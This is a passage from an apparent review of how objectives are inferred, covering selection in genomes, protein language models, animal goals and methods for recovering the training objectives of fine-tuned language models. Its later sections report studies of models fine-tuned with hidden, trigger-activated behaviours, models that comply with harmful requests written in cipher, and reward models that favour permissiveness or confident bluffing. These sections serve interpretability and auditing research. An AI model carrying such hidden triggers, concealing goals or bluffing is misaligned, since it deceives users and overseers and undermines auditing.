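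In real populations, many variants change at once, and a useless one may spread because it sits in the same genomes as a useful one. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness inference tested by in silico population genetics*, tested two methods that account for this. *Marginal path likelihood* models drift but, in its simplest version, ignores epistasis. *Transient quasi-linkage equilibrium* includes interactions between pairs of sites but treats the population as infinite. The two methods had agreed surprisingly often on data from the virus that causes COVID-19, and the researchers wanted to know whether both were right or both were wrong in the same way.

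Zeng and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 individuals with 25 variable sites for 30 generations. When each site affected fitness independently, both methods recovered the effects of individual sites well from a single run. Stronger selection made it easier to rank genotypes correctly by fitness, including the fittest 5%, but both methods then underestimated the largest effects. In their discussion, they note that inference fails when effects are small and mutation is frequent.

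In simulations with epistasis, the method that includes interactions ranked genotypes better when interactions were responsible for most of the variation in fitness, while marginal path likelihood did better when the independent effects were large. Combining several runs of evolution helped, mainly for the method with interactions, but the gains usually levelled off after about five runs. The simulations used the same kinds of mutation, selection and drift that the methods assume, with no geography and no change in what selection favoured, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what the methods can do with real data.

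Separate runs of evolution also occur in nature. After an infection, the immune cells that make antibodies mutate, and those whose antibodies better bind the pathogen multiply. Wong, Walczak and Mora (2026), in *Statistical survey of the adaptive landscapes of 10,000 antibodies*, compared families of these cells in 20 healthy people. Some families in different people had started from nearly the same antibody, which suggests they were responding to the same pathogen.

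For many of the gene segments examined, 40–60% of the family pairs that started from the same antibody shared at least one amino acid change, two to three times the rate for pairs that started from different antibodies. Mutations that leave the protein unchanged showed no such excess, so a tendency of certain sites to mutate can't explain it. The families evolved in different bodies, so later shared ancestry can't explain it either.

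### Measuring mutants directly

Biologists can also run a *deep mutational scan*, in which they make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works or how fast cells carrying it grow. Teufel and colleagues report that such measurements have significantly improved mutation-selection models in specific cases. But biologists can measure only a tiny fraction of the possible genotypes. Otwinowski and Plotkin (2014), in *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis*, cite a study of HIV that tested about 70,000 out of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰.

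Researchers use a statistical model to estimate the fitness of genotypes they haven't measured, and Otwinowski and Plotkin show that this introduces a bias of its own. They created artificial fitness functions for genomes with 20 sites. A model with an effect for every site and every pair of sites has 211 coefficients. It recovered fitness without bias from 250 measured genotypes, but with only 150 it underestimated high fitness and overestimated low fitness. This bias comes from a penalty on large coefficients, which analysts need when data are scarce.

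If the true function also contained interactions among three sites, the bias remained even with 5,000 genotypes. When a model explains 80% of the variation, genotypes whose fitness is 10 units above the mean get predictions that average only 8 units above it. The problem was worse for genotypes taken from a simulated population under selection. The model fitted those genotypes very well but made large errors for others one or two mutations away.

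So a model that is too simple does harm here, although it helped Weinstein and colleagues. Laboratory measurements record each mutant's effect directly, so they contain no distortion from ancestry for such a model to leave out.

### Whether larger sequence models help

*Protein language models* are neural networks that learn from millions of sequences across many protein families, usually by predicting hidden amino acids. To score a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new and original amino acids. If Weinstein and colleagues are right, making these models larger should eventually stop improving their fitness predictions. They note that this had already happened with ProGen2, which kept getting better at describing sequences as it grew but got worse at predicting fitness.

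*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in ESM2, a family of six models with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. Across 154 laboratory experiments, the scores from the model with 650 million parameters matched the results better than those from the models with 3 billion and 15 billion.

In experiments on the human protein PTEN, about 20% of mutations were harmful. The smallest model scored nearly all mutations as harmless, and the largest scored most of them as very harmful. Both models' scores had rank correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. The scores from a model with 150 million parameters had correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for the protein's stability.

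Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. A model that is almost certain of the original amino acid at every site gives every alternative a very low probability, so its scores can't distinguish the sites that matter from those that don't. Predictions were best when the model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, and models of all sizes did about equally well at that level. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) also found, across hundreds of deep mutational scans, that the probability a model gives to a protein predicts how well the model estimates the effects of mutations.

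That probability can change for reasons unrelated to fitness. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of an earlier model that differed only in the random choices during training. For a protein called Mafg, one copy gave the original amino acids a typical probability of 0.33 and another gave them 0.10. Models trained on a single protein family didn't have this problem.

More data has not steadily improved accuracy either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compares 14 versions of one model, each trained on the sequences in a public database in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Their accuracy on 213 sets of measurements rose and fell from year to year. *From Likelihood to Fitness* (2025), which covers genome models as well as protein models, attributes the lack of steady improvement to ancestry and uneven sampling, which influence the scores more as a model's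 capacity grows. Its proposed correction to the scores improves predictions without making the model larger.

Sequence models may still have room to improve, though the evidence is against simply making them larger. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) challenges the view that models trained only on sequences are inherently limited, reporting high accuracy from a method that combines what several ESM models have learned into one.

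Researchers can also separate selection from mutation in antibodies, because they can often reconstruct the unmutated gene and study the mutation process separately. Wong and colleagues found that existing antibody language models had mostly learned patterns unrelated to selection, such as which sites mutate most often. After they rescaled the models' scores, they found signs of selection that matched their own estimates from pairs of people. *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* (2026) builds the separation into the model from the start, correcting for mutation across whole antibodies as dividing 0.70 by 0.50 did for the gene with three versions. Its model predicted the effects of mutations on antibodies better than several standard language models, including the 650-million-parameter ESM2.

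## What studies of animals show about fitness and goals

Genome data are evidence about the objective that natural selection optimises. Many animals also seem to have goals of their own, such as finding food, a mate or a warm place to rest, and fitness measurements do not record these goals. How much a biologist can infer about an animal's goals from the selection objective, or the reverse, depends on how closely natural selection has matched the two.

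### Reverse engineering an organism

Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, imagines that a divine engineer made all living things and tries to work out what the engineer wanted to maximise. His method is reverse engineering, which means assuming that a device had a purpose and asking what problem it would be good at solving. A future archaeologist who found a slide rule would conclude that it was for calculating, because its logarithmic scales are too precise to be accidental. It would also be handy for drawing lines or buttering bread, but neither job needs a sliding middle piece. Kosoy's measure relies on a similar idea, because a goal scores higher when fewer alternatives would serve it equally well.

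If an engineer had designed the cheetah, its teeth, eyes and leg muscles would suggest that the goal was to kill gazelles. The gazelle's body would suggest the opposite goal, keeping gazelles alive and starving cheetahs. Dawkins explains both designs by the survival of DNA. Genes survive in cheetahs by building bodies that catch gazelles, and in gazelles by building bodies that escape.

Some traits fit this answer but not its rivals. Male songbirds spend dangerous amounts of time and energy singing, which makes no sense if the objective is the survival of the individual or the welfare of the species. It does make sense if females prefer singers, because the singers' genes then spread. Dawkins also considers how a body shares out calcium. If one leg bone in gibbons never broke, selection should thin it until it broke about as often as the next most durable bone, since the calcium could strengthen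 other bones or go into milk. (Equal breakage is the right balance only if every break does equal harm. If some breaks are worse than others, a biologist could estimate how much worse from the thickness of each bone and how much extra calcium would strengthen it.)

However, nobody could infer from a cheetah's anatomy that its goal is DNA survival without already knowing about natural selection. The anatomy alone suggests that the goal is killing gazelles, which is a means to DNA survival. MEG, the measure of goal-directedness from MacDermott and colleagues, similarly tends to score a means at least as high as the end it serves. Dawkins's method also doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. Tyler's video *God's Utility Function*, which borrows Dawkins's title and question, proposes an answer based on maximum entropy rather than DNA survival.

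Reverse engineering also assumes that the engineer did a good job. Critics use the term *adaptationism* for the habit of assuming, without further proof, that every trait is an optimal solution. Dawkins complains in *Constraints on Perfection* that biologists who study what traits are for often face this accusation. Without some limit on how imperfect an animal can be, any objective would fit it, as with the maker of the heating controller.

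### Real costs and implied costs

In their 1981 book *Quantitative Ethology*, the biologists David McFarland and Alasdair Houston apply the mathematics of optimal control to animals. They distinguish the cost that an environment imposes from the cost that an animal's behaviour implies. The two match only if the animal is perfectly adapted to its environment.

Suppose a sparrow feeds on seeds in the open, where hawks can catch it. It finds seeds more slowly as the easy ones run out, and it flies back to cover when the rate drops to three a minute. If the sparrow is weighing food against danger, its behaviour implies that three seeds are just worth the danger of a minute in the open.

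A biologist can separately measure how many seeds it actually takes to offset the danger of a minute in the open. Suppose that a minute in the open carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and that each seed raises the sparrow's chance of surviving the night by 1 in 20,000. Two seeds then offset the danger of one minute, so the sparrow would be more likely to survive if it stayed until its feeding rate fell to two seeds a minute.

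The biologist can use the real cost to predict what a well-adapted sparrow would do, but not what the sparrow wants. It might fear hawks, dislike open sky, or follow a fixed rule about feeding rates. An implied cost of three seeds might mean that hawks were more common when selection shaped the sparrow's behaviour, that selection never produced the best rule, or that the biologist left out a cost, such as getting cold. If the hawks disappeared, the real cost would fall to zero at once, but the sparrows might keep leaving at three seeds a minute for many generations.

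### Inferring what a worm seeks

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) applied IRL to a small worm, *C. elegans*. Worms raised at a constant temperature later move towards that temperature if they had plenty of food, and avoid it if they had none.

The researchers kept worms at 20°C and then placed 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate of agar that was warmer on one side than the other. The plates had no food, and each covered one of three temperature ranges (14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C). Software tracked the worms for an hour. Fed worms gathered near 20°C in all three ranges.

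A worm can't know where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature it feels and how fast that temperature is changing. They assumed that a worm making no effort would keep going in roughly the same direction, with some random variation. It gets a reward that depends on its state and pays a cost for departing from this passive movement. The best policy is then

*π*(*s*′|*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*′|*s*) exp(*v*(*s*′)),

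where *p* is the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ passively, and *v* is the value of the new state, meaning the future reward minus the future cost of effort. Suppose that a passive worm would be equally likely to get warmer or cooler, but real worms get warmer three times as often. The warmer state's value must then be higher by ln 3, or 1.10. Passive movement has the same role here as mutation had for the gene with three versions, and ignoring it would make a worm's momentum look like a preference.

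The reward follows from the values:

*r*(*s*) = *v*(*s*) − ln Σ *p*(*s*′|*s*) exp(*v*(*s*′)).

Yamaguchi and colleagues divided the possible states into a grid and looked for the values that made the recorded movements most likely, with a penalty for large differences in value between neighbouring squares. On artificial data with known values, this penalty reduced the squared error by 88%.

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. Values were also higher when the worm was warming up below 20°C or cooling down above it. Fed worms also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, even away from 20°C. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures, and they escaped using only the temperature, not its rate of change. The value of a state includes rewards the worm expects later, so a high value for warming up at 17°C does not mean that the worm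 enjoys warming up. The researchers treat the reward as the worm's preference, but they base most of their interpretation on the values.

Four checks supported the results for fed worms. Temperature and its rate of change together predicted new movements significantly better than temperature alone. Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C. Both the movement towards 20°C and the movement along lines of constant temperature appeared less strongly in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The analysis also gave a similar result for a strain that lacked a pair of neurons not needed for finding the right temperature.

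The researchers also removed the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature. Worms without these neurons headed for the cold, and their inferred values no longer depended on the rate of temperature change. This supports the conclusion that normal fed worms use that rate.

None of these checks can establish that the worm represents a reward. The shuffled data only rule out the possibility that the worms wander without any strategy, and a simulation based on a good description of behaviour should reproduce that behaviour whether or not the worm represents a reward. The method also missed the worms' sharp turns, which made up only a small part of the data. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the fed worms' strategy to proportional-derivative control, in which a device responds to the size of an error and how fast the error is changing. Such a device needs no internal search, so they may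 have recovered only what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective.

The experiment separates the inferred reward from fitness. There was no food on the plates, so the fed worms gained no meal by reaching 20°C. Fed and starved worms belonged to the same strain and had practically the same genome, but their preferences were opposite. The genome therefore sets a rule for how a worm's experience determines its preference, rather than containing a preferred temperature that someone could read off. Recovering that rule would require comparing many groups of worms with different histories.

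### Whether organisms pursue fitness

Yudkowsky (2007) takes the distinction in his title, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An animal acts on the traits that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they still help. Similarly, a screwdriver is designed to turn screws, but it doesn't reshape itself to fit a different screw.

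Biologists once modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness. According to a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), few thought animals actually decide this way, and Tooby and Cosmides explicitly rejected the idea in the late 1980s. They proposed instead that animals have separate adaptations for dealing with things that usually correlate with fitness, such as food, mates and offspring. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Okasha asks more generally whether statements about organisms' goals are literally true, a human bias, or a useful way of thinking.

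Soares uses thought experiments to test whether people care only about genetic fitness. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with reasoning that served your genes better, and to make you just attractive enough to cancel any effect on your love life. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would not. A refusal is weak evidence on its own, because someone who cared only about fitness might also refuse if accepting would make other people distrust them. A better test is whether parents would still love their children if the children no longer had genomes. If they would, they care about their children rather than their genes.

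*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* questions whether evolution selected for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. The breeder lets all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed. If every breeding moth contributes equally, the frequency of the gene variant for paleness rises from 60% to 67.5%. Its fitness is about 1.4 times that of the dark variant. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figure only measures how strong that selection was. *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar view after comparing four definitions of fitness, and adds that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

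The trait that natural selection favours keeps changing. Dark moths did better than pale ones in England's sooty cities, but this reversed once the air was clean. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. When a few bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once all the plants have trunks, each produces less fruit than the original bushes did because it puts so much energy into its trunk.

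Dawkins also uses tall trees, but as evidence for a single objective. Both accounts can be right about the trees, because at each step the taller plants leave more offspring than their neighbours, even while the average number of offspring falls. Selection raises a gene's share of the next generation, which need not benefit the population.

A commenter on the moth example objects that a breeder's choice of colour determines which moths survive, whereas in the wild, survival determines which colour spreads. The objective "whatever helps moths survive and reproduce" therefore predicts both changes of colour, which a preference for any one colour could not do. This is a good reason to treat fitness as the selection objective, but it doesn't show that moths want fitness or anything else.

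Some argue that training may produce AI systems that don't want what their trainers rewarded, because evolution selected humans for fitness and they use contraception. *Genetic fitness is a measure* replies that people still want most of what selection favoured, including sex, having children and protecting them. In a 2022 poll, 78% of people had or wanted children. The number of children people want has always depended on circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. Some societies limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception. One study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded it after 54 of 141 births.

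Both sides accept the weaker claim that a goal can persist after it stops having the effect for which selection favoured it. They disagree about how far behaviour is likely to drift as a result.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell judges alignment by its outcome, estimating that humans have been over 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. Critics reply that selection acts mainly on a gene's share of the population. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours will spread even if it makes everyone less fertile and the species dies out. The critics also note that many people knowingly have fewer children than they could.

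Even if the number of copies is the right measure, a high number is not evidence of a goal. Similarly, a person's large bank balance is not evidence that their liver has the goal of making money. Cannell agrees that most people do not consciously pursue fitness, and suspects that creatures built to do only that would have fared worse. But he thinks some people do seem to pursue it, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines.

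### The taste for sugar

For most of human history, calories were scarce, and people who liked sugar were more likely to survive and have children. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more of similar foods. In a famine, someone who seeks sweetness, calories or fitness will eat sugar, so watching people in a famine would not reveal which they seek. Other situations would:

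| Situation | Seeks sweetness | Seeks calories | Seeks fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in a famine | Eats it | Eats it | Eats it |
| A sweetener known to have no calories | Eats it | Ignores it | Ignores it unless it helps in some other way |
| Plenty of calories but too few vitamins | Prefers sweets | Prefers rich food | Prefers vegetables |
| A tasteless pill that doubles the number of surviving children | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it |

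Yudkowsky and Grognor use the third situation in *Adaptation Executors*. If taste buds optimised for fitness, people on a diet of cheeseburgers would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. This doesn't happen, which is evidence against fitness as the objective. It doesn't show whether the objective is sweetness or calories, because cheeseburgers and sweets are both high in calories. Distinguishing those two would require the sweetener, which is sweet but has no calories.

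A person may also want something that their taste buds do not detect. Someone who chooses a diet drink to lose weight likes sweetness but wants to avoid calories, and someone who refuses dessert may still find it delicious. An experimenter would therefore need to measure how much people like a food separately from whether they choose it.

Yudkowsky says that nobody who deliberately pursued genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This claim is too strong, because one cookie has almost no effect on how many children a person has. Choices with a large effect, such as whether to take the pill in the table, would be better evidence.

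Another objection is that people might pursue fitness but do it badly. *Deprecated*, a reply to Soares that its author later withdrew, suggests that a mediocre maximiser might rely on rough substitutes for what it wants. Someone who ate sweets for their taste would then look the same as someone who wanted fitness and used sweetness as a sign of it. Mindermann and Armstrong describe this ambiguity between goals and errors, but new information can help resolve it. A person who used sweetness only as a sign of fitness should lose interest in sweets after learning that the sign was wrong. Yudkowsky knows that chocolate is harmful but still likes it, and wishes only that someone would make it less harmful.

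The effect of the selection objective would appear over a much longer period. If people with a strong taste for sugar had fewer children, and their children inherited the taste, the population's taste for sugar would weaken over many generations. This could happen even if each person's taste stayed the same throughout their life and nobody cared about fitness.

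## What experiments on trained networks recover

Researchers can train an artificial neural network on an objective of their choice and check whether a method recovers it, which biologists can rarely do with an animal. Depending on the method, researchers examine the finished weights, the weights before and after further training, the numbers the network computes internally, or its outputs.

### Weights alone

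Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 small image classifiers and saved the weights of each at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. For each classifier, they chose the training settings at random, including one of five image datasets, one of three optimisers (rules for updating the weights) and one of four ways to choose the starting weights. They trained another network, a *meta-classifier*, to predict a setting from the weights.

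Weights are hard to compare directly because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes. The weights of two networks with the same training can therefore differ more than those of two networks with different training, so the meta-classifier had to learn from examples which patterns to detect.

In one test, all the networks had the same architecture, with 92,868 weights each. The meta-classifier predicted five of six settings with fairly high accuracy and failed only on batch size, the number of images used for each update. A much simpler classifier that used only summary statistics for each layer did nearly as well on some settings. It identified the training images mainly from the filters in the first layer, and the optimiser mainly from the bias weights. Another meta-classifier performed well with only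 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network.

The experiment varied the training images but not the form of the objective, since every network minimised cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low probability for the correct label. Training a network to label handwritten digits still has a different selection objective from training it to label clothes. Identifying which images a network was trained on therefore recovers part of its selection objective, though only as a choice from a list of five.

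Later work relies less on labels. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) trained networks to compress the weights of other networks into short summaries. Schürholt used these summaries to predict how well a network performs, how far its training had progressed and which settings its maker used, and also to generate weights for new networks.

Predicting a training setting is much easier than recovering an unknown objective. Eilertsen and colleagues had thousands of labelled networks from the same random process as the networks they tested, and their classifier only had to choose among a few options. Given a network trained with a fourth optimiser, it would still output one of the three it was trained on. Someone with a single undocumented network has no such list of options and no thousands of examples. No number of examples would let a classifier distinguish two rewards that produce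 the same weights, as in the all-red mazes.

### The reward implied by two models

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Someone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for the fine-tuning objective in the difference between them.

In one common kind of fine-tuning, a *reward model* scores each reply, and a penalty keeps the language model close to a *reference model*, usually the version before fine-tuning. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, write the resulting reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* as

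*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β*(ln *π*(*y*|*x*) − ln *π*ᵣₑ𝒻(*y*|*x*)).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* and *π*ᵣₑ𝒻 are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and reference models give to the reply, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Fine-tuning raises the average of this quantity over the model's own replies.

To find the best possible *π*, define a candidate

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) = *π*ᵣₑ𝒻(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)/*Z*(*x*),

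where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r* in terms of *π*\*. If we substitute that into the quantity above and average over replies, the reference model cancels and leaves

*β* ln *Z*(*x*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*|*x*) ln(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*\*(*y*|*x*)).

The first term doesn't depend on *π*. The sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between *π* and *π*\*, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The best *π* is therefore *π*\*, and a perfectly fine-tuned model satisfies

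*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*ᵣₑ𝒻(*y*|*x*)) + *β* ln *Z*(*x*).

Suppose the reference model gives a friendly reply and a curt one probabilities of 0.5 each, the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and *β* is 0.1. The friendly reply's reward is then higher by 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.14. If the reference model had already given the friendly reply a probability of 0.8, the same fine-tuned model would imply no difference in reward. Recovering the reward therefore requires dividing the fine-tuned model's probabilities by the reference model's, just as mutation had to be divided out for genomes.

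The last term depends only on the prompt, so we can't compare the rewards of replies to different prompts. This doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. Unlike the inverse soft Bellman formula, this formula doesn't require a model of the environment, because the reward is for a whole reply and only the words the model picks are added to the text.

The formula needs *β*, without which we know the gaps between rewards only up to scale. It also needs the right reference model. If developers fine-tuned a model in two stages and we compare the final model with the one from before the first stage, we attribute the effects of both stages to a single reward.

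The inference is also accurate only if training reached the optimum. If training stopped when the friendly reply had a probability of 0.7, we would infer a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.14. This error would matter less if training fell short by the same proportion everywhere, but a rare kind of prompt may have had hardly any training. On prompts that never came up in training, the ratio measures how training on other prompts changed the model's replies, and the reward model might have scored those replies quite differently.

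The calculation would not expose a false assumption, because it produces a reward for any two models that give every reply some probability, even if the second only learned to imitate documents. It also produces a separate number for each reply, and there are too many possible replies to list, so an investigator still has to find out what the highly rewarded ones have in common.

### Putting the difference into words

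In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for words that fine-tuning made more likely. A language model scores every *token* (a word or piece of a word) and converts these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities for what comes next. At any point in a text, the difference between two models' logits for a token equals the log ratio of their probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token. The tokens whose logits rose most therefore have the highest log ratios.

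Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text, record the 100 tokens at each position whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, and count how often each token recurs. About 1,000 samples of 30 tokens each are enough. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to raise the logits of related words even in unrelated text, so the investigator doesn't have to guess the subject first. The method needs only the two models' logits, which anyone with both sets of weights can compute.

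For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and code comments, Kocher and colleagues also sorted the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. One group was about baking, and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. The method recovers traces of the training data, and an investigator has to judge which of them relate to an objective.

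Another approach trains a model to describe changes to its own parameters. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tuned parameters as *θ*₀ + *τ*, where *θ*₀ is the original model and *τ* is the change, and the task is to answer questions about *τ* in plain language. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this by creating thousands of changes whose descriptions they already knew.

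Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a different hidden topic. One version brought up basketball in its answers, but only if the user's message began with a particular code. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that works with any of these versions. The adapter is meant to make a version name its hidden topic when someone asks what it was trained on.

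The test used 100 held-out versions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For one of the models tested, the adapter averaged 4.76. Without an adapter, the fine-tuned model scored 1.21 when asked the question directly and 1.38 when asked 20 varied questions. The adapter did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

A second adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics, no better than asking the question directly. The topic adapter did about as badly on headlines. Each adapter had learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of change. The same difficulty arose with labelled collections, although here the answers were words rather than items on a short list.

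Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the code that set off the hidden behaviour. It failed on all 100 test versions of each of the five models. They compare the task to examining a program that scrambles its input and prints "yes" if the result matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could be very hard. An investigator might therefore learn what a network can do without learning what triggers it.

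In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and a much more varied collection of trained models. Some introduce errors when asked to fix spelling, some always recommend the cheapest home, and some play down fire risks. After the main training, they trained the adapter further to give accurate reports rather than invented ones. In tests on smaller models, the adapter described new behaviours correctly 37.7% of the time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

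This adapter transferred better. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests when they were written in cipher, and replied in cipher. The adapter had not been trained on anything similar. A program condensed its reports into five guesses, which included the right one in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the missing refusals but never mentioned the cipher, so the behaviour was again easier to recover than its trigger.

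Comparing two models can't expose an objective that both of them have. If pretraining gave a model a goal and fine-tuning left it alone, the log ratio would not reveal it. Shenoy and colleagues tested a related case by planting a behaviour before they trained the adapter, so that it was part of the original model. With the adapter, the models reported the behaviour in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when it was planted afterwards. Without the adapter, they never reported it.

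### Activations

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They depend on the input as well as the weights, so an investigator has to choose the inputs. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one experiment in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an automated investigator tried to work out what a model's fine-tuning had been about. It formed hypotheses from ten of an oracle's descriptions, then tested them by questioning the original and fine-tuned models.

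An oracle can also fail to report information that is available to it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to use a secret word internally without giving it away, as in the party game Taboo. They then trained oracles on these models, and some of the oracles became unable to report the word that had been present throughout their training. The word could still be decoded from the oracle's own activations, so the fault lay in how the oracle turned those activations into an answer. An oracle's failure to mention a goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal is absent.

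Another technique compares a network's average activations on ordinary text before and after fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues tested it against their own method while mixing increasing amounts of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, up to twice as much as the text of interest. Their method found more relevant words at every ratio, and an automated investigator that received those words made better guesses. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, so success on a model fine-tuned on a single odd subject may not carry over to a commercial model fine-tuned on many tasks at once.

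### Outputs and reward signals

*Insights from the Inverse* tests whether IRL can recover a language model's training reward from its replies. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward for avoiding toxic language.

Researchers paired non-toxic replies from the fine-tuned model with toxic replies from the model before fine-tuning, then looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic reply in each pair higher, with a double penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. The reward was a weighted sum of the original model's internal features for each reply. On 500 sentences that people had labelled as toxic or not, the recovered rewards classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

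These figures overstate how much the method would reveal about an unknown objective. The researchers chose the pairs by toxicity, so they had already supplied the distinction they meant the reward to reveal. If the fine-tuning had also rewarded long replies, the method would not have been set up to detect that. Still, the result depends on the fine-tuning. When the researchers used a badly fine-tuned version of the smaller model, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

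Fine-tuning a fresh model with the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as fine-tuning with the true reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the true one. For the larger model, both rewards had little effect, lowering the probability from 23.7% to 22.3% and 22.2% respectively.

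The search went through 60 candidate reward functions. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different amounts of reward. Some mainly punished toxic replies, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. *Insights from the Inverse* treats this variety as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But it also makes it unclear which reward function the original developers used, as the proofs predict.

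Chen and colleagues' method, Obj-Disco, requires more information, including copies of the model saved throughout fine-tuning and the reward that each reply received. It breaks this reward down into a few weighted objectives in plain language. A language model compares replies to the same prompts from different stages of training and suggests trends, such as "increase response length". Another model scores every reply on each suggested trend. Obj-Disco keeps the suggestion that best improves its prediction of the reward, then repeats the process on the prompts where its predictions are still worst.

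It also checks that other models score the replies similarly from the description alone, and that scores follow a smooth trend over training. To test the finished list, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a new model on the weighted objectives. Across several tasks and reward models, it earned over 90% of the true reward that the original fine-tuned model earned. This measure doesn't subtract what a model earns before fine-tuning, so 90% would be less impressive if the starting model already earned 80%.

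A better test of whether the method finds something unexpected used a public reward model for helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Chen and colleagues repeated the search 34 times and counted how often each method found an undesirable objective of this kind:

| Method | Runs that found one |
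|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from 15 objectives written in advance | 44.1% |
| Choosing from three objectives written in advance | 23.5% |
| Proposing many objectives and filtering them | 20.6% |
| Proposing objectives from one random sample | 0% |

The method found a serious problem three times when it had all the saved copies, compared with once in four trials with only the first and last. But someone who has only the final weights has neither the copies nor the rewards. Obj-Disco translates a reward that developers can already compute into words they can understand, which is a different problem from inferring an unknown reward.

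In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe ARGO, which turns a reward model into a marking guide, or *rubric*. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to choose between pairs of replies. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write rubrics that lead the second to make the same choices as the reward model.

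They applied ARGO to reward models built from two groups' preferences. The rubric for ordinary users ranked relevance and usable results above accuracy, and rewarded concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also favoured replies that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident. The rubric for experts who knew OpenAI's policies favoured short, direct answers and penalised false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. Some of these differences may arise because the two groups judged different prompts and replies.

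For ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to people's choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. They note that one rubric may be too coarse for varied tasks, and that nobody yet knows how reliably editing a rubric would change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

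ARGO needs the reward model and paired replies, but no access to the language model that the reward will train. Its rubrics can therefore describe the selection objective before that training happens. If a rubric includes a confident style among its criteria, that is a reason to check whether the trained model bluffs, but the rubric can't show whether it does.

### Tests with a planted objective

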